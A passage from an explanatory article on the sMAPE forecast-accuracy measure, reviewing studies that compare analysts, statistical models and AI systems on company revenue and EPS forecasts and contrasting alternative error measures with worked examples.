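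A scorer who wants fewer losses in the sample can choose companies using information that was public before anyone made a forecast, for example by requiring a profit in each of the last three years. The result won't apply to young or struggling companies, but forecasters can't influence which companies are included. Companies that later make a loss have to stay in the sample. If 3 out of 100 make a loss that nobody expected, they add 6 percentage points to everyone's average. A forecaster who predicted one of those losses and scored 20% on it would have an average 1.8 points lower than the others.

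## What have studies that scored company forecasts with sMAPE found?

Four studies have used sMAPE to score real forecasts of company results, and two of them included professional analysts.

Haque and colleagues at JPMorganChase compared analysts with AI research agents, which plan a task, search the web and write a long report. *Forecasting Company Fundamentals* (Divo, Endress and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 forecasting models with one another and with analysts. *CAME* (Wu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) forecast revenue at technology companies from past figures and company documents. *Forecasting Revenue with Its Customer-Base Drivers* (Kim, McCarthy and Lee, 2026) forecast sales from card payments.

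| Study | Companies | Forecast | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues | 25 large US companies | Six items from the accounts | One to three fiscal years |
| Divo and colleagues | 2,527 companies worldwide | Five items from the accounts | One to four quarters |
| Wu and colleagues | 12 large technology companies | Revenue | One quarter |
| Kim and colleagues | 966 companies that sell to consumers | Weekly card spending | Up to 11 months |

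### Analysts against AI research agents

Haque and colleagues picked their 25 companies at random from the technology, financial and health care companies in the S&P 500. They collected 100 professional reports on these companies, covering the first two quarters of fiscal 2025, from two research firms they call Firm A and Firm B.

The four agents came from OpenAI, Google, xAI (Grok) and Perplexity, and ran on 2025 models that newer ones have since overtaken. For each professional report, the agents wrote their own on the same company and date, following an outline that an OpenAI model had extracted from the firm's reports. The table gives each forecaster's sMAPE, and its last two rows are plain averages of the published scores.

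| Item | OpenAI | Gemini | Grok | Perplexity | Firm A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 24.7% | 22.6% | 18.7% | 23.9% | 10.6% |
| EBITDA | 12.1% | 22.5% | 10.8% | 38.6% | 6.6% |
| Operating income | 16.8% | 29.2% | 19.3% | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Net income | 16.6% | 21.6% | 14.3% | 18.8% | 7.4% |
| Free cash flow | 18.5% | 9.5% | 12.6% | 15.6% | 51.9% |
| EPS | 39.1% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 33.6% | 27.6% |
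| Overall, as published | 21.5% | 23.1% | 17.5% | 27.6% | 17.1% |
| Plain mean of the six items | 21.3% | 22.1% | 17.1% | 26.7% | 18.3% |
| Mean without free cash flow | 21.9% | 24.6% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 11.5% |

Firm A's analysts clearly beat every agent on revenue, EBITDA, operating income and net income. On operating income, their sMAPE is less than a third of the best agent's. Haque and colleagues attribute this to the analysts forecasting each product line and quarter and adjusting for what management has said about the coming year, while the agents forecast only annual totals for the whole company.

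Some of the agents' reports were also internally inconsistent. The text of one report on a bank assumed that revenue would grow 8% a year from 2022 to 2029, but its table showed revenue rising from $128.7 billion to $250 billion, which is 9.9% a year. At 8%, revenue in 2029 would be about $221 billion, which differs from the table's figure by 12.5% on the sMAPE scale. A scorer's choice between the two forecasts could therefore matter more than the agent's skill.

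### Free cash flow decides the overall winner

Firm A beats Grok by about a third of a point in the published overall row. Grok leads by more than a point in the plain mean of the six items, but Firm A leads by 6.5 points if free cash flow is left out. These differences are due to Firm A's score of 51.9% on free cash flow.

The weighting behind the overall row therefore matters a great deal. Haque and colleagues don't state it, but it can be estimated by trial and error. If the other five items count equally, a weight of a little over 10% for free cash flow fits all four agents' overall scores, while a weight of about 14% fits Firm A's. Such weights would be expected if the overall row averaged all the individual forecasts and some free cash flow forecasts were missing, perhaps those for banks, where the item means little. In that case, the agents' free cash flow scores would cover fewer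 companies than Firm A's, and the free cash flow row would compare averages over different companies.

If free cash flow had the same weight in Firm A's overall score as in the agents', a little over 10%, Firm A would score 15.7%, nearly two points better than Grok. If free cash flow counted for more than about 14% for both, Grok would win. The sample is also too small for the published gap to mean much. If Firm A made 50 free cash flow forecasts, changing the score on one of them from 10% to 200% would raise its overall score by about half a point, which is more than its published lead.

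The 51.9% is hard to believe as a forecasting error. Forecasts would average that much if, for example, they were all too high or too low by a factor of about 1.7, or if more than a fifth had the wrong sign and the rest scored 10%. Neither is likely from analysts who were within about 7% on net income. A mismatch in the definition of free cash flow could more easily produce it. The professional reports value companies from their expected free cash flows, and for that purpose analysts often calculate free cash flow before interest payments. The usual figure, defined in section 1, is after interest.

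### Other scores that don't fit together

A large company's share count rarely changes by more than a few percent in a year, so Firm A's error should be about the same on EPS as on net income. Instead, its sMAPE is 7.4% on net income and 27.6% on EPS. Firm B's reports contain forecasts of only revenue and EPS, and its scores point to the same problem:

| Item | OpenAI | Gemini | Grok | Perplexity | Firm B |
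|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 20.4% | 16.9% | 17.3% | 23.6% | 21.7% |
| EPS | 34.6% | 23.8% | 16.2% | 10.3% | 3.7% |

Firm B covered the same companies and quarters as Firm A, but its EPS error is about an eighth as large. Skill is unlikely to explain such a gap between two professional firms. The gap could easily arise if the two firms forecast different versions of EPS and the scorers compared both with the same actuals. The difference between reported and adjusted earnings alone can be that large, as the factory example in section 7 showed.

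The revenue errors, by contrast, look too large. A forecast that misses revenue usually misses profit by a larger percentage, but Firm B's error on revenue is six times its error on EPS, and Firm A's is twice its error on operating income. The banks in the sample may explain this. A bank that receives 100 in interest and fees and pays its depositors 30 can report revenue of 100 or 70, and a perfect forecast of one figure scores 35% against the other. If the forecast and reported figures differed in this way at seven of the 25 companies and the other 18 forecasts scored 2%, the average would be 11.3%, close to Firm A's 10.6%.

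In one example from the paper, a professional report forecast Apple's fiscal 2025 revenue at $400.1 billion, and an agent's report forecast $405.2 billion. Apple reported $416.2 billion, so the professional forecast has an sMAPE of 3.9% and the agent's 2.7%. These scores suggest that ordinary misses are far smaller than the averages in the tables.

Haque and colleagues also tested ordinary language models with web search. GPT-4o mini, a small model, scored 18.6% on revenue, better than OpenAI's research agent, but 74.8% on EBITDA. Perplexity's Sonar Pro scored 20.8% on EPS, better than Firm A and all four agents. The agents spend far longer on research but did not consistently beat these models, which suggests that the revenue and EPS scores may not mostly measure forecasting skill.

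Most of the scored forecasts also cover a shorter horizon than the one to three years that Haque and colleagues describe. The paper came out in April 2026, when most companies had reported no full year later than fiscal 2025, and the professional reports date from that year too. Most of the scores can therefore only be for a year that was already under way, which makes errors of 19% to 25% on revenue even stranger.

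The paper also doesn't include a no-change forecast. By the arithmetic in section 6, such a forecast would match Firm A's 10.6% on revenue if every company grew about 11%, and would beat it if they grew more slowly. Haque and colleagues conclude that the agents trail "professional and consensus baselines", but their accuracy tables have no consensus column. The study is good evidence that analysts beat these agents on profit forecasts within the fiscal year, but it is weak evidence about the size of the lead and can't show whether either group forecast well.

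### Hindsight leakage

An analyst's report has a publication date, so readers can be sure the analyst didn't know what happened afterwards. They can't be sure of this when an AI system writes a report "as of" a past date. If later information affects the forecast, the test suffers from hindsight leakage.

Haque and colleagues had the agents write all their reports after the corresponding professional reports had come out, and sometimes after the company had announced its results. They instructed the agents to use and cite only information available by the date of the professional report. When they checked the reports, nearly all citations complied.

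That check is useful but covers only the sources an agent cites. An agent reads many more pages than it cites, and even a line in a list of search results can reveal a company's profit. A search engine can also rank older articles higher if their topics later turned out to matter. If a model's training data include the period in question, the model may have memorized the outcome, and an instruction to ignore later information can't reliably remove that memory.

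What an agent reads can change its score a lot even if it never copies the answer. Suppose an agent would have forecast 100 and the company reports 110. If something the agent read moves its forecast to 105, its sMAPE falls from 9.5% to 4.7%.

Hindsight can only have helped the agents, since the analysts had none. Firm A's lead on the income statement therefore holds, and might have been wider in a live test. Grok's near tie on the overall score is less reliable. Haque and colleagues could test for leakage by checking, in the reports they already have, whether the agents did better on companies that had announced results before the agents wrote. It would be safest for the agents to submit their forecasts before anyone knows the results.

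Wu and colleagues faced a similar problem because their test goes back 28 quarters. They use a document or past revenue figure only if it was public by the forecast date. This excludes later documents, but not what a language model learned in training. They removed company names from the models' prompts, but acknowledge that a model could still identify a company from its financial details.

The proposed method, CAME, is less exposed to memorized results because a statistical formula sets the level of the forecast. A language model only picks out passages from company documents and labels each as good or bad for revenue. Even so, a model that has memorized a strong quarter might label an ambiguous sentence as good news.

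### A no-change forecast against 24 models

Divo and colleagues tested the widest range of forecasting methods. They used 2,527 companies that were publicly traded throughout 2009–2023 and had been worth at least €1 billion at some point. The models forecast revenue, operating income, net income, cash from operations and equity (assets minus liabilities). Starting with four years of data, the researchers trained each model on the quarters so far, had it forecast the next four, then moved forward a quarter and repeated the process, for 40 rounds in all.

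In the table, NLinear applies a simple linear formula to changes from the last value. The GRU and the LSTM are recurrent neural networks, which process a series one quarter at a time and keep a running memory. Divo and colleagues also compared year-ahead revenue forecasts with analysts' forecasts for 88% of the companies.

| Forecaster | All five items: sMAPE | All five items: squared error | Revenue: sMAPE | Revenue: absolute error | Revenue: squared error |
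|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-change | 48.2% | 0.438 | 46.4% | 0.177 | 0.090 |
| NLinear | 49.9% | 0.487 | 45.8% | 0.172 | 0.083 |
| LSTM | 53.5% | 0.395 | 47.7% | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| GRU | 54.0% | 0.378 | 47.3% | 0.182 | 0.088 |
| Theta (automatic) | 53.7% | 0.611 | 52.1% | 0.215 | 0.128 |
| Analysts | | | 30.5% | 0.199 | 0.273 |

Over all five items, Divo and colleagues name the no-change forecast as the best on sMAPE, while the GRU has the lowest squared error. Their table shows an even lower sMAPE, about 42%, for two versions of Chronos, the pretrained model from section 6, and for a network called xLSTM-Mixer. Those three rows look faulty because each is almost the same in the revenue-only and five-item comparisons, and their other scores are inconsistent with each other. For example, the square root of xLSTM-Mixer's mean squared error is about 0.66, but its published root mean squared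 error is 0.233. The journal version, by Divo, Endress and colleagues (2025), has the same scores and conclusion.

The no-change forecast does well partly because Divo and colleagues averaged revenue, profit and cash flow over the last twelve months, so three of the four quarters in the next quarter's figure are already known. If a company had revenue of 25 in each of the last four quarters and 30 in the next, the twelve-month total rises from 100 to 105. A no-change forecast has an sMAPE of 4.9% for the total and 18.2% for the quarter alone.

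### Percentages of numbers without a zero

The sMAPE scores in the table are far higher than good revenue forecasts normally get, mostly because Divo and colleagues computed them on transformed data. They divided each company's revenue by its total assets and its income items by its revenue. Then they subtracted the average over all companies and quarters from each item and divided by the standard deviation. After this step, a revenue value of zero means that the company's ratio of revenue to assets equals the average, not that it had no revenue.

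This suits the training of neural networks and does little harm to squared error, but it removes the meaning of a percentage. The lowest revenue value in the transformed data is 1.48 standard deviations below the average. If that company's revenue was close to zero, the average ratio must be about 1.48 standard deviations above zero. One can then work out what happens to a forecast that is 5% too high:

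| Company's ratio of revenue to assets | sMAPE on the original ratio | sMAPE on the transformed data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 standard deviations below average | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 below average | 4.9% | 38% |
| Exactly average | 4.9% | 200% |
| 1 above average | 4.9% | 11.7% |
| 5 above average | 4.9% | 6.3% |

The same error can score anywhere from 1.2% to 200%, depending on how far the company is from average. The median company is 0.2 standard deviations below average, where scores are badly inflated. Scores for profit items are distorted in the same way, in addition to sMAPE's existing problems with losses. Because errors on typical companies count for so much, this sMAPE mainly measures precision on companies near the average.

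On that basis, the analysts do much better than the models, with 30.5% against 45.8% for NLinear. But their squared error is about three times that of most models, and their absolute error is higher than NLinear's or the no-change forecast's. Divo and colleagues suggest that the analysts' errors are more in proportion to the values they forecast. In these data, though, a small value means that a company is close to the average, not that the company is small.

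Both sets of scores could arise if analysts were very accurate on ordinary companies and badly wrong on a few. The analysts' data contained some extreme outliers, and Divo and colleagues left out scores more than four standard deviations away. The transformed data contain revenue divided by assets, but an analyst who forecasts revenue may not forecast assets. Scoring the forecast then requires an assets figure from another source, and the choice of figure affects the error.

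Divo and colleagues say the analysts and the models were comparably accurate overall. That is fair if all the measures count equally, but revenue in dollars or euros would have been a better test, because sMAPE works best on large positive numbers.

They also used the forecasts to pick shares, choosing the 50 companies with the highest forecast revenue relative to market value including debt. When the portfolio was updated yearly, the one based on analysts' forecasts returned 17.3% a year, the one based on the GRU's forecasts 13.4%, and a market index 14.7%. A portfolio based on perfect knowledge of future revenue returned only 15.8%, less than the one based on analysts' forecasts, so a portfolio's return isn't a reliable check on how accurate the revenue forecasts were.

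### What company guidance is worth

Wu and colleagues used the actual revenue of 12 companies, including Apple, Nvidia, Intel and Tesla, all of which have revenue far above zero. (This is a different study from the master's thesis by Wu in section 6.) They forecast each company's revenue one quarter ahead for 28 quarters, making 336 forecasts in total.

CAME starts with an "anchor", the forecast of a statistical model chosen from a fixed set by how well each model did in earlier quarters. If the company has given no guidance for the quarter, CAME may correct the anchor for the anchor model's errors in similar past quarters. It then derives possible adjustments from passages in company documents, past quarters with similar news, and any revenue range that management has given. Each adjustment is a change in the logarithm of revenue, and CAME takes their weighted average.

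Suppose the anchor is 100, the estimate from the documents is a log change of +0.05 with a weight of 0.6, and the estimate from similar past quarters is no change with a weight of 0.4. The weighted average is 0.03, so the forecast is 100 × e^0.03, or about 103. If management has only spoken about revenue in general terms, CAME makes half the adjustment and forecasts 101.5. A small log ratio is almost equal to the sMAPE (section 2), so an adjustment of 0.03 can improve or worsen the score by at most about 3 points.

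| Method | sMAPE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, regulatory filings only | 21.2% | 31.3% |
| Language model, past revenue only | 9.8% | 9.4% |
| Chronos-Bolt (pretrained forecasting model) | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Statistical anchor | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Language model, past revenue and earnings call | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Language model, past revenue and guidance | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| CAME | 5.9% | 5.8% |

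The improvement from 7.0% to 5.9% is unlikely to be due to chance. Wu and colleagues resampled the companies many times and found that CAME's gain over the anchor was between 0.7 and 1.4 points in 95% of cases. CAME also beat the anchor on the 96 forecasts for fiscal 2024 and 2025, which they had held out while developing the method, but its lead over the language model with guidance on those forecasts could be due to chance.

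Guidance made a larger difference than the choice of model. The anchor's sMAPE was 4.1% for quarters in which management had given a numerical revenue forecast and 14.4% for quarters without any guidance. Some of this gap may come from differences between companies that give guidance and those that don't, but the language model also improved by about three points when it was given the guidance figures. A comparison between analysts and AI systems may measure access to information instead of forecasting skill unless both had the same guidance.

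The results for the language model that read earnings calls show how sMAPE can understate large errors. The model beats the anchor on sMAPE (6.7% against 7.0%), but its MAPE is more than two points worse, and its root mean squared error averages 5.3 billion against the anchor's 3.0 billion. A few forecasts that were far too high could explain this. If two of the 336 forecasts were six times the actual revenue, they would add 3.0 points to MAPE but only 0.9 to sMAPE. A user who picked this model for its sMAPE could get an obviously absurd forecast once every few years.

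Wu and colleagues weighted each company equally. This doesn't affect the overall scores, because each company has 28 quarters, but it does affect the scores split by guidance. Intel, for example, has only two quarters with vague guidance, but they count as much as all of another company's quarters in that group. Weighted by the number of forecasts, the anchor's scores in the three guidance groups average 8.5%, compared with 7.0% for the full test. The group scores are therefore useful for comparing two methods on the same quarters, but they don't measure the error of a typical forecast in each group.

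### When errors cancel

Kim and colleagues broke sales down into the number of customers a company gains, how often they order again and how much they spend per order, and forecast each for every weekly group of new customers. Their data come from the card payments of about 2.3 million Americans from 2016 to early 2020, at companies ranging from restaurants to department stores. For example, 2,086 people became customers of the furniture retailer Wayfair in one week in January 2017. They placed 2,223 orders that week, including 137 repeat orders, and spent an average of about $247 per order, for total sales of about $549,000.

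A neural network was trained to forecast all three quantities together, using data up to March 2019, and tested on the next 11 months. Its average sMAPE on total sales was about 30% lower than that of the best established customer-based model. It was only 2.65% lower than that of a similar network that forecast total sales directly, and this difference was not statistically significant. These reductions are relative, so a 2.65% reduction would lower an sMAPE of 20%, for example, to about 19.5%.

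Forecasting the parts therefore improved sMAPE on total sales only a little compared with forecasting the total. But errors in the parts can cancel out in the total. A forecast with 10% too many orders and 10% too little spending per order misses total sales by only 1%. For this reason, Kim and colleagues also checked whether each model attributed changes in sales to the right customer behavior. On this check, their network had the lower error in 23 of 24 comparisons with other models. A manager who needs to know why sales will fall could therefore prefer it, even though the simpler network's sMAPE on total sales is almost as good.

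Their scores can't be compared with an analyst's sMAPE for reported revenue, because card payments by a panel of shoppers are only part of a company's revenue, and weekly errors can cancel out over a quarter or year. If sales are 100 in each of two weeks and the forecasts are 110 and 90, the average weekly sMAPE is about 10%, but the forecast of the two-week total is exactly right. An analyst with a 5% error on yearly revenue could thus be less accurate than a model with a 10% error on weekly sales.

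Kim and colleagues chose sMAPE partly because they say it treats over- and under-predictions symmetrically, but it doesn't treat misses of the same dollar size equally (see section 2).

### What the results have in common

Simple methods did well against more complex systems, and better information improved forecasts. Divo and colleagues found that a no-change forecast was hard to beat. In the study by Wu and colleagues, a statistical anchor beat a language model that had only past revenue, but the language model did better than the anchor after receiving management's guidance. Analysts routinely use such guidance, which is consistent with their forecasting profits more accurately than the AI agents did.

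These studies don't show how well analysts or AI systems forecast two or three years ahead. Haque and colleagues set out to test that, but the actual results for most of those years didn't exist yet. The other studies stop at a year or less. Forecasters could rank differently at longer horizons, because guidance is scarcer and growth has more time to change.

All four studies use the 0 to 200% scale, but their scores don't mean the same thing. A score of 6% for quarterly revenue in dollars is close to a typical percentage error. A score of 46% on standardised ratios isn't a percentage of anything a company reports, and an overall score of 17% that includes free cash flow may depend mostly on how the scorers define that item. sMAPE was easiest to interpret for large positive amounts that the forecaster and the scorer defined the same way. Even for those amounts, a second measure was necessary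 to reveal the language model's large errors.

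## What should be reported instead of sMAPE, or beside it?

The language model that read earnings calls had a better sMAPE than a simple statistical forecast, although its worst misses were far larger. A scorer could use many other measures to catch this, but each has its own faults, which are easiest to see if one scores the same forecasts with all of them.

### Four companies and two forecasters

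The companies and figures here are invented. The first table gives revenue in millions of dollars.

| Company | Last year | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom company (large, stable) | 50,000 | 50,800 | 52,000 | 51,000 |
| Software firm (fast-growing) | 400 | 500 | 620 | 600 |
| Food distributor (thin margin) | 8,000 | 8,300 | 8,100 | 8,200 |
| Biotech firm (loss-making) | 100 | 110 | 125 | 120 |

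A is nearly right about the telecom company but too cautious about the two small, growing firms. B is close on the small firms and $1 billion too high on the telecom company. These are their scores, and lower is better on every measure:

| Revenue measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| sMAPE | 7.1% | 2.6% | B |
| Absolute log ratio × 100 | 7.1 | 2.6 | B |
| Arctangent error | 0.066 | 0.027 | B |
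| Pooled percentage error | 0.7% | 1.9% | A |
| MASE, four years of accounts | 0.60 | 0.74 | A |
| MASE, five years of accounts | 0.53 | 0.40 | B |
| Error relative to no-change, ordinary mean | 0.43 | 0.46 | A |
| Error relative to no-change, geometric mean | 0.40 | 0.33 | B |

The first three measures agree because they all look at each company's error in proportion to its size. The others need more explanation.

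### Log ratios and pooled errors for revenue

The absolute log ratio is the measure that sMAPE resembles when errors are small (section 2):

average absolute log ratio = (100 / n) × Σ |ln(forecast / actual)|

Tofallis proposes replacing MAPE with the log ratio, and finds it far better at picking the right model when errors grow in proportion to the quantity being forecast, as they usually do for revenue. The optimal forecast is the geometric mean if the log ratios are squared, and the median if their absolute values are used. For the young company whose revenue is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 240, the geometric mean is 106 and the median is 100.

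The log ratio also doesn't penalize hedging. For the drug company with equal chances of 50 and 200, every forecast from 50 to 200 has the same expected absolute log ratio, whereas under sMAPE the worst forecast in that range is 100.

The log ratio's main weakness is that it is undefined for zero or negative amounts. A common repair is to add 1 to both numbers before taking logarithms, but then the score depends on the units. A's forecast for the software firm scores 18.2 in millions of dollars and 6.5 in billions. The log ratio also has no upper limit. One forecast that is 1,000 times too high adds about 7 points to the average of 100 forecasts, compared with 2 points for sMAPE and 1,000 for MAPE. Adding 7 points is probably about right, since it is enough for someone to notice.

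The pooled percentage error, which section 7 used for several years of one company, also works across companies:

pooled error = Σ |forecast − actual| / Σ |actual|

Hewamalage and colleagues list the pooled error as the normalised deviation when the sums run over a whole dataset. In the example, the telecom company accounts for 85% of all revenue, so it decides the result. If B had forecast the other three companies perfectly, its pooled error would only have fallen from 1.9% to 1.7%, still far above A's 0.7%.

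That is a fault for judging who forecasts companies better, but an advantage for someone who wants to know the total sales of an industry. The optimal forecast is close to the median as long as no single company makes up much of the total. If one does, its own result moves the denominator, and the measure starts to reward low forecasts, as MAPE does.

### Measures that need a benchmark or a history

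MASE, defined in section 5, divides each error by the company's average past change. Revenue at the software firm, the distributor and the biotech firm had changed by an average of 100, 200 and 20 a year, respectively. The telecom company's revenue had grown by 500 in each of the last three years, so B's error of 1,000 becomes 2.0 and A has the lower MASE.

Now suppose the scorer finds one more year of accounts, in which the telecom company bought a rival and its revenue rose by 4,500. The company's average change becomes 1,500, B's scaled miss shrinks to 0.67, and B wins, although neither forecast has changed. One unusual year hardly matters in a long history, but many companies have only a few years of comparable accounts.

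Longer horizons make this worse. Hewamalage and colleagues advise dividing errors several steps ahead by past changes over the same number of steps, which removes the mismatch described in section 5. But five years of accounts contain four one-year changes and only two three-year changes, which overlap.

Relative error divides a forecast's error by the no-change forecast's error in the same year, rather than by past changes. Armstrong and Collopy offered it as a simpler alternative to Theil's U2, an older statistic for the same purpose that only 2% of 145 forecasters preferred in a 1982 survey. Forecaster A's errors are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 times those of the no-change forecast, and B's are 1.0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25 times. The ordinary mean of these ratios puts A slightly ahead, but the geometric mean, which treats halving and doubling the benchmark's error as equal and opposite, puts B ahead.

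A single forecast can badly distort either average. If the distributor's revenue had come in at 8,001, the no-change forecast would have missed by 1, and the ratios would have been 299 for A and 99 for B. A forecaster who copies the no-change forecast scores exactly 1 every time. In theory, if revenue could land anywhere near last year's figure, every other forecast has an infinite expected ratio, so the ordinary mean rewards copying. Clipping extreme ratios, as Armstrong and Collopy suggested, limits this effect. The geometric mean has the opposite problem, because one perfect forecast makes the average zero, however bad the rest are.

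Averaging the errors first and then dividing by the benchmark's average is safer. The no-change forecast has an average log ratio of 15.8 on the four companies, so A's error is 45% of the benchmark's and B's is 17%. Both scores have the same divisor, so the division can't change who wins. It only shows how much better each forecaster was than a trivial rule.

### Earnings per share

The same two forecasters also predicted EPS, in dollars. The last column gives the share price on the day they did so.

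| Company | Last year | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Actual | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom company | 4.00 | 4.05 | 4.30 | 4.10 | 60 |
| Software firm | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 45 |
| Food distributor | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Biotech firm | −1.00 | −0.90 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 6 |

The pooled row uses net income, with share counts of 1,000, 50, 200 and 100 million for the four companies. Past changes in EPS averaged 0.10 at the first three companies and 0.40 at the biotech firm.

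| EPS measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| sMAPE | 48.2% | 89.5% | A |
| Absolute log ratio | undefined | undefined | |
| Arctangent error | 0.53 | 0.62 | A |
| Pooled percentage error of net income | 3.1% | 7.0% | A |
| MASE, four years of accounts | 1.13 | 1.63 | A |
| Error relative to no-change, ordinary mean | 0.50 | 0.88 | A |
| Error divided by share price | 2.8% | 2.4% | B |

A beats B on almost every measure, but for different reasons. On sMAPE, more than half of B's total comes from the biotech firm, where B forecast a small profit and scored the maximum error of 200%. B's forecast for that firm was still closer than A's, missing by 40 cents instead of 60.

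Pooling EPS itself would be a mistake, because the weights would depend on how many shares each company has. A's errors add up to 0.90, less than B's 0.95. If the biotech firm merged every ten of its shares into one, its EPS figures would grow tenfold, and B would have the lower total, 4.55 against A's 6.30.

### The arctangent error in practice

The arctangent error, introduced in section 7, is the average of arctan(|forecast − actual| / |actual|). It is finite even when the actual is zero, which is an advantage for earnings, but it still divides by the actual, so it keeps MAPE's preference for low forecasts. For the young company with possible revenues of 50, 100 and 240, the best-scoring forecast is still 50. It also keeps some of the incentive to bet on one sign. When EPS has a 60% chance of being 1.00 and a 40% chance of being −0.50, forecasting 1.00 gives an expected error of 0.50,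 while forecasting the mean of 0.40 gives 0.75.

Kuryłek (2026), in *Beating the Machine*, used it to compare Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small language model, with a very simple rule on 267 Polish companies. The rule forecasts that each quarter's EPS will equal that of the same quarter a year earlier. Gemini received past EPS and the companies' official reports, and had to work through revenue, costs, tax and the number of shares. These are the results for 2019:

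| Measure | Same quarter last year | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Arctangent error | 0.687 | 0.725 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.705 | 0.655 |
| Root mean squared error | 0.937 | 0.861 |

The simple rule does better on the arctangent error and Gemini does better on the other two measures, and Kuryłek's tests found all three differences statistically significant. The results probably differ because those two measures use EPS in plain currency, so companies with high EPS count most, while the arctangent error weights every company similarly. Kuryłek also chose one of Gemini's settings by its arctangent error on 2019, the test year, so Gemini did worse on that measure despite a small unfair advantage.

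The comparison with a forecast of zero is more worrying. Such a forecast is always 100% off, and the arctangent of 1 is 0.785, so forecasting zero EPS for all 267 companies in every quarter would have scored 0.785 or better. Gemini's 0.725 is not much better than that, and its fourth-quarter score of 0.787 is slightly worse. Both forecasts may have been useful for companies with steady profits, but a reader can't tell from this average.

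### Dividing by share price or total assets

Accounting researchers usually avoid the actual altogether and divide the EPS error by the share price from before the results:

price-scaled error = |forecast EPS − actual EPS| / earlier share price

Dividing the EPS error by share price works even when earnings are zero or negative, because the price is always positive. A stock split changes EPS and price in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the score. The forecaster can't influence the denominator, so the optimal forecast for each company is the median. Investors can read the score as the error in earnings per dollar invested.

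Dividing errors by share price can mislead because share prices reflect much more than the size of a business. Suppose EPS forecasts for the telecom company and the software firm are both 22% off. The miss is 1.5% of the share price at the telecom company but only 0.4% at the software firm, because investors pay much more per dollar of the software firm's earnings. Forecasts therefore look more accurate for companies whose share prices are high relative to their earnings. If a market slump halves share prices, every score doubles even though the forecasts are no less accurate.

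Low-priced shares can also dominate the average. In the example, B wins because of the biotech firm, whose share price is $6. If its price had been $12, the scores would have been 1.5% for A and 1.6% for B, and A would have won.

*The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (Li, Tu and Zhou, 2024) scored forecasts this way. In it, GPT-4, which newer models have long overtaken, forecast next-quarter EPS from 6,848 earnings press releases and recent accounts. Its average error was 0.048 of the share price, against 0.032 for analysts. On a $50 share, the analysts' figure would be a miss of $1.60, which is far too much for a typical company. A small number of companies with very low share prices probably account for much of both averages. Analysts also did better on a measure that doesn't depend on the scaling, correctly predicting whether earnings would rise or fall 71.1% of the time, compared with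 49.3% for GPT-4.

Dividing the error in net income by total assets avoids stock market swings. If the four companies have assets of $100 billion, $900 million, $2 billion and $300 million, the average errors are 5.4% for A and 4.1% for B, so B again has the lower error. But reported assets depend on the industry and on accounting rules. A software firm that records its research as an immediate cost shows few assets and gets a high scaled error, while a bank, whose loans all count as assets, gets a very low one.

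### Smyl's modified sMAPE

Slawek Smyl, the winner of M4, proposes a modified sMAPE in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE* (Smyl, 2025). It is meant to handle both large values and series with many zeros, provided that forecasts and actuals are never negative. That condition excludes every item in an analyst's table except revenue, and revenue at most listed companies is far from zero. The modified version could therefore help only with companies that have no sales yet, such as a biotech firm before its first product.

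Its abbreviation, msMAPE, is also the one Hewamalage and colleagues use for Suilin's 2017 version with a floor (section 7), so a study that reports an "msMAPE" has to print the formula. Kolassa, who thinks forecasters should not use sMAPE at all, answered Smyl's proposal with the call for simulations described in section 3.

### Scoring against analysts as a group

Another approach is to report how often a forecaster comes closer than the analysts, regardless of the size of the error. But "beating the analysts" can mean several things. Suppose a company's actual EPS is 1.00 and five analysts forecast 0.90, 0.94, 0.98, 1.08 and 1.12. Their errors are 0.10, 0.06, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.12, so the median error is 0.08 and the smallest is 0.02. The median forecast, 0.98, is also off by 0.02, and the mean forecast, 1.004, is off by 0.004. A model that forecasts 1.05 is off by 0.05, so it beats the median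 analyst but loses to the best analyst and to the consensus, whether that is the mean or the median forecast.

*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) reported such comparisons for 13 openly available language models. The models read part of a company's quarterly report, the company's rankings against other companies and a summary of analysts' expectations, then forecast EPS for the next quarter. The analysts' forecasts came from I/B/E/S, a large commercial database, and predated the report. The strongest models beat the median individual analyst in roughly 40 to 43% of cases and the best analyst in roughly 22 to 25%.

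A forecaster as good as a typical analyst would beat the median analyst about half the time, so these models were somewhat worse, even though they had a newer document and knew the consensus. They had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

The figure for the best analyst is harder to interpret because it depends on how many analysts covered each company. If a company has three analysts and the model is as good as each of them, it will beat all three a quarter of the time. With 19 analysts, it will do so only 5% of the time. A rate of 22 to 25% could therefore be ordinary or remarkable.

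Averages can also hide how often model forecasts fall outside the range of analysts' forecasts. Wang and colleagues worked out where each model forecast would rank among the analysts' forecasts. The average was the 43rd percentile, near the middle, but only 41% of the model forecasts fell within the analysts' range, while 35% were below the lowest analyst forecast and 24% were above the highest.

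When Wang and colleagues asked the models to start from the consensus and adjust it, 59.5% of forecasts fell within the range. But the average absolute error rose by 10.8, apparently in dollars per share. The instructions limited adjustments to $3, so a rise that large must come mostly from the consensus figures. A few mismatched records, such as EPS from before and after a share split, could produce it. The beat rates are less sensitive to such records because each company counts as one win or loss, however large the error.

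That strength is also the weakness of a beat rate, because a forecaster can win 60% of the comparisons by a cent each and lose the rest by a dollar. A beat rate also gives anyone who knows the consensus an incentive to forecast just above or below it, on whichever side EPS is more likely to fall. Suppose the consensus is 1.00, and a forecaster believes EPS will be about 1.10, with a standard deviation of 0.10. An honest forecast of 1.10 beats the consensus whenever EPS is above 1.05, which has a 69% chance. A forecast of 1.01 beats it whenever EPS is above 1.005, which has an 83% chance.

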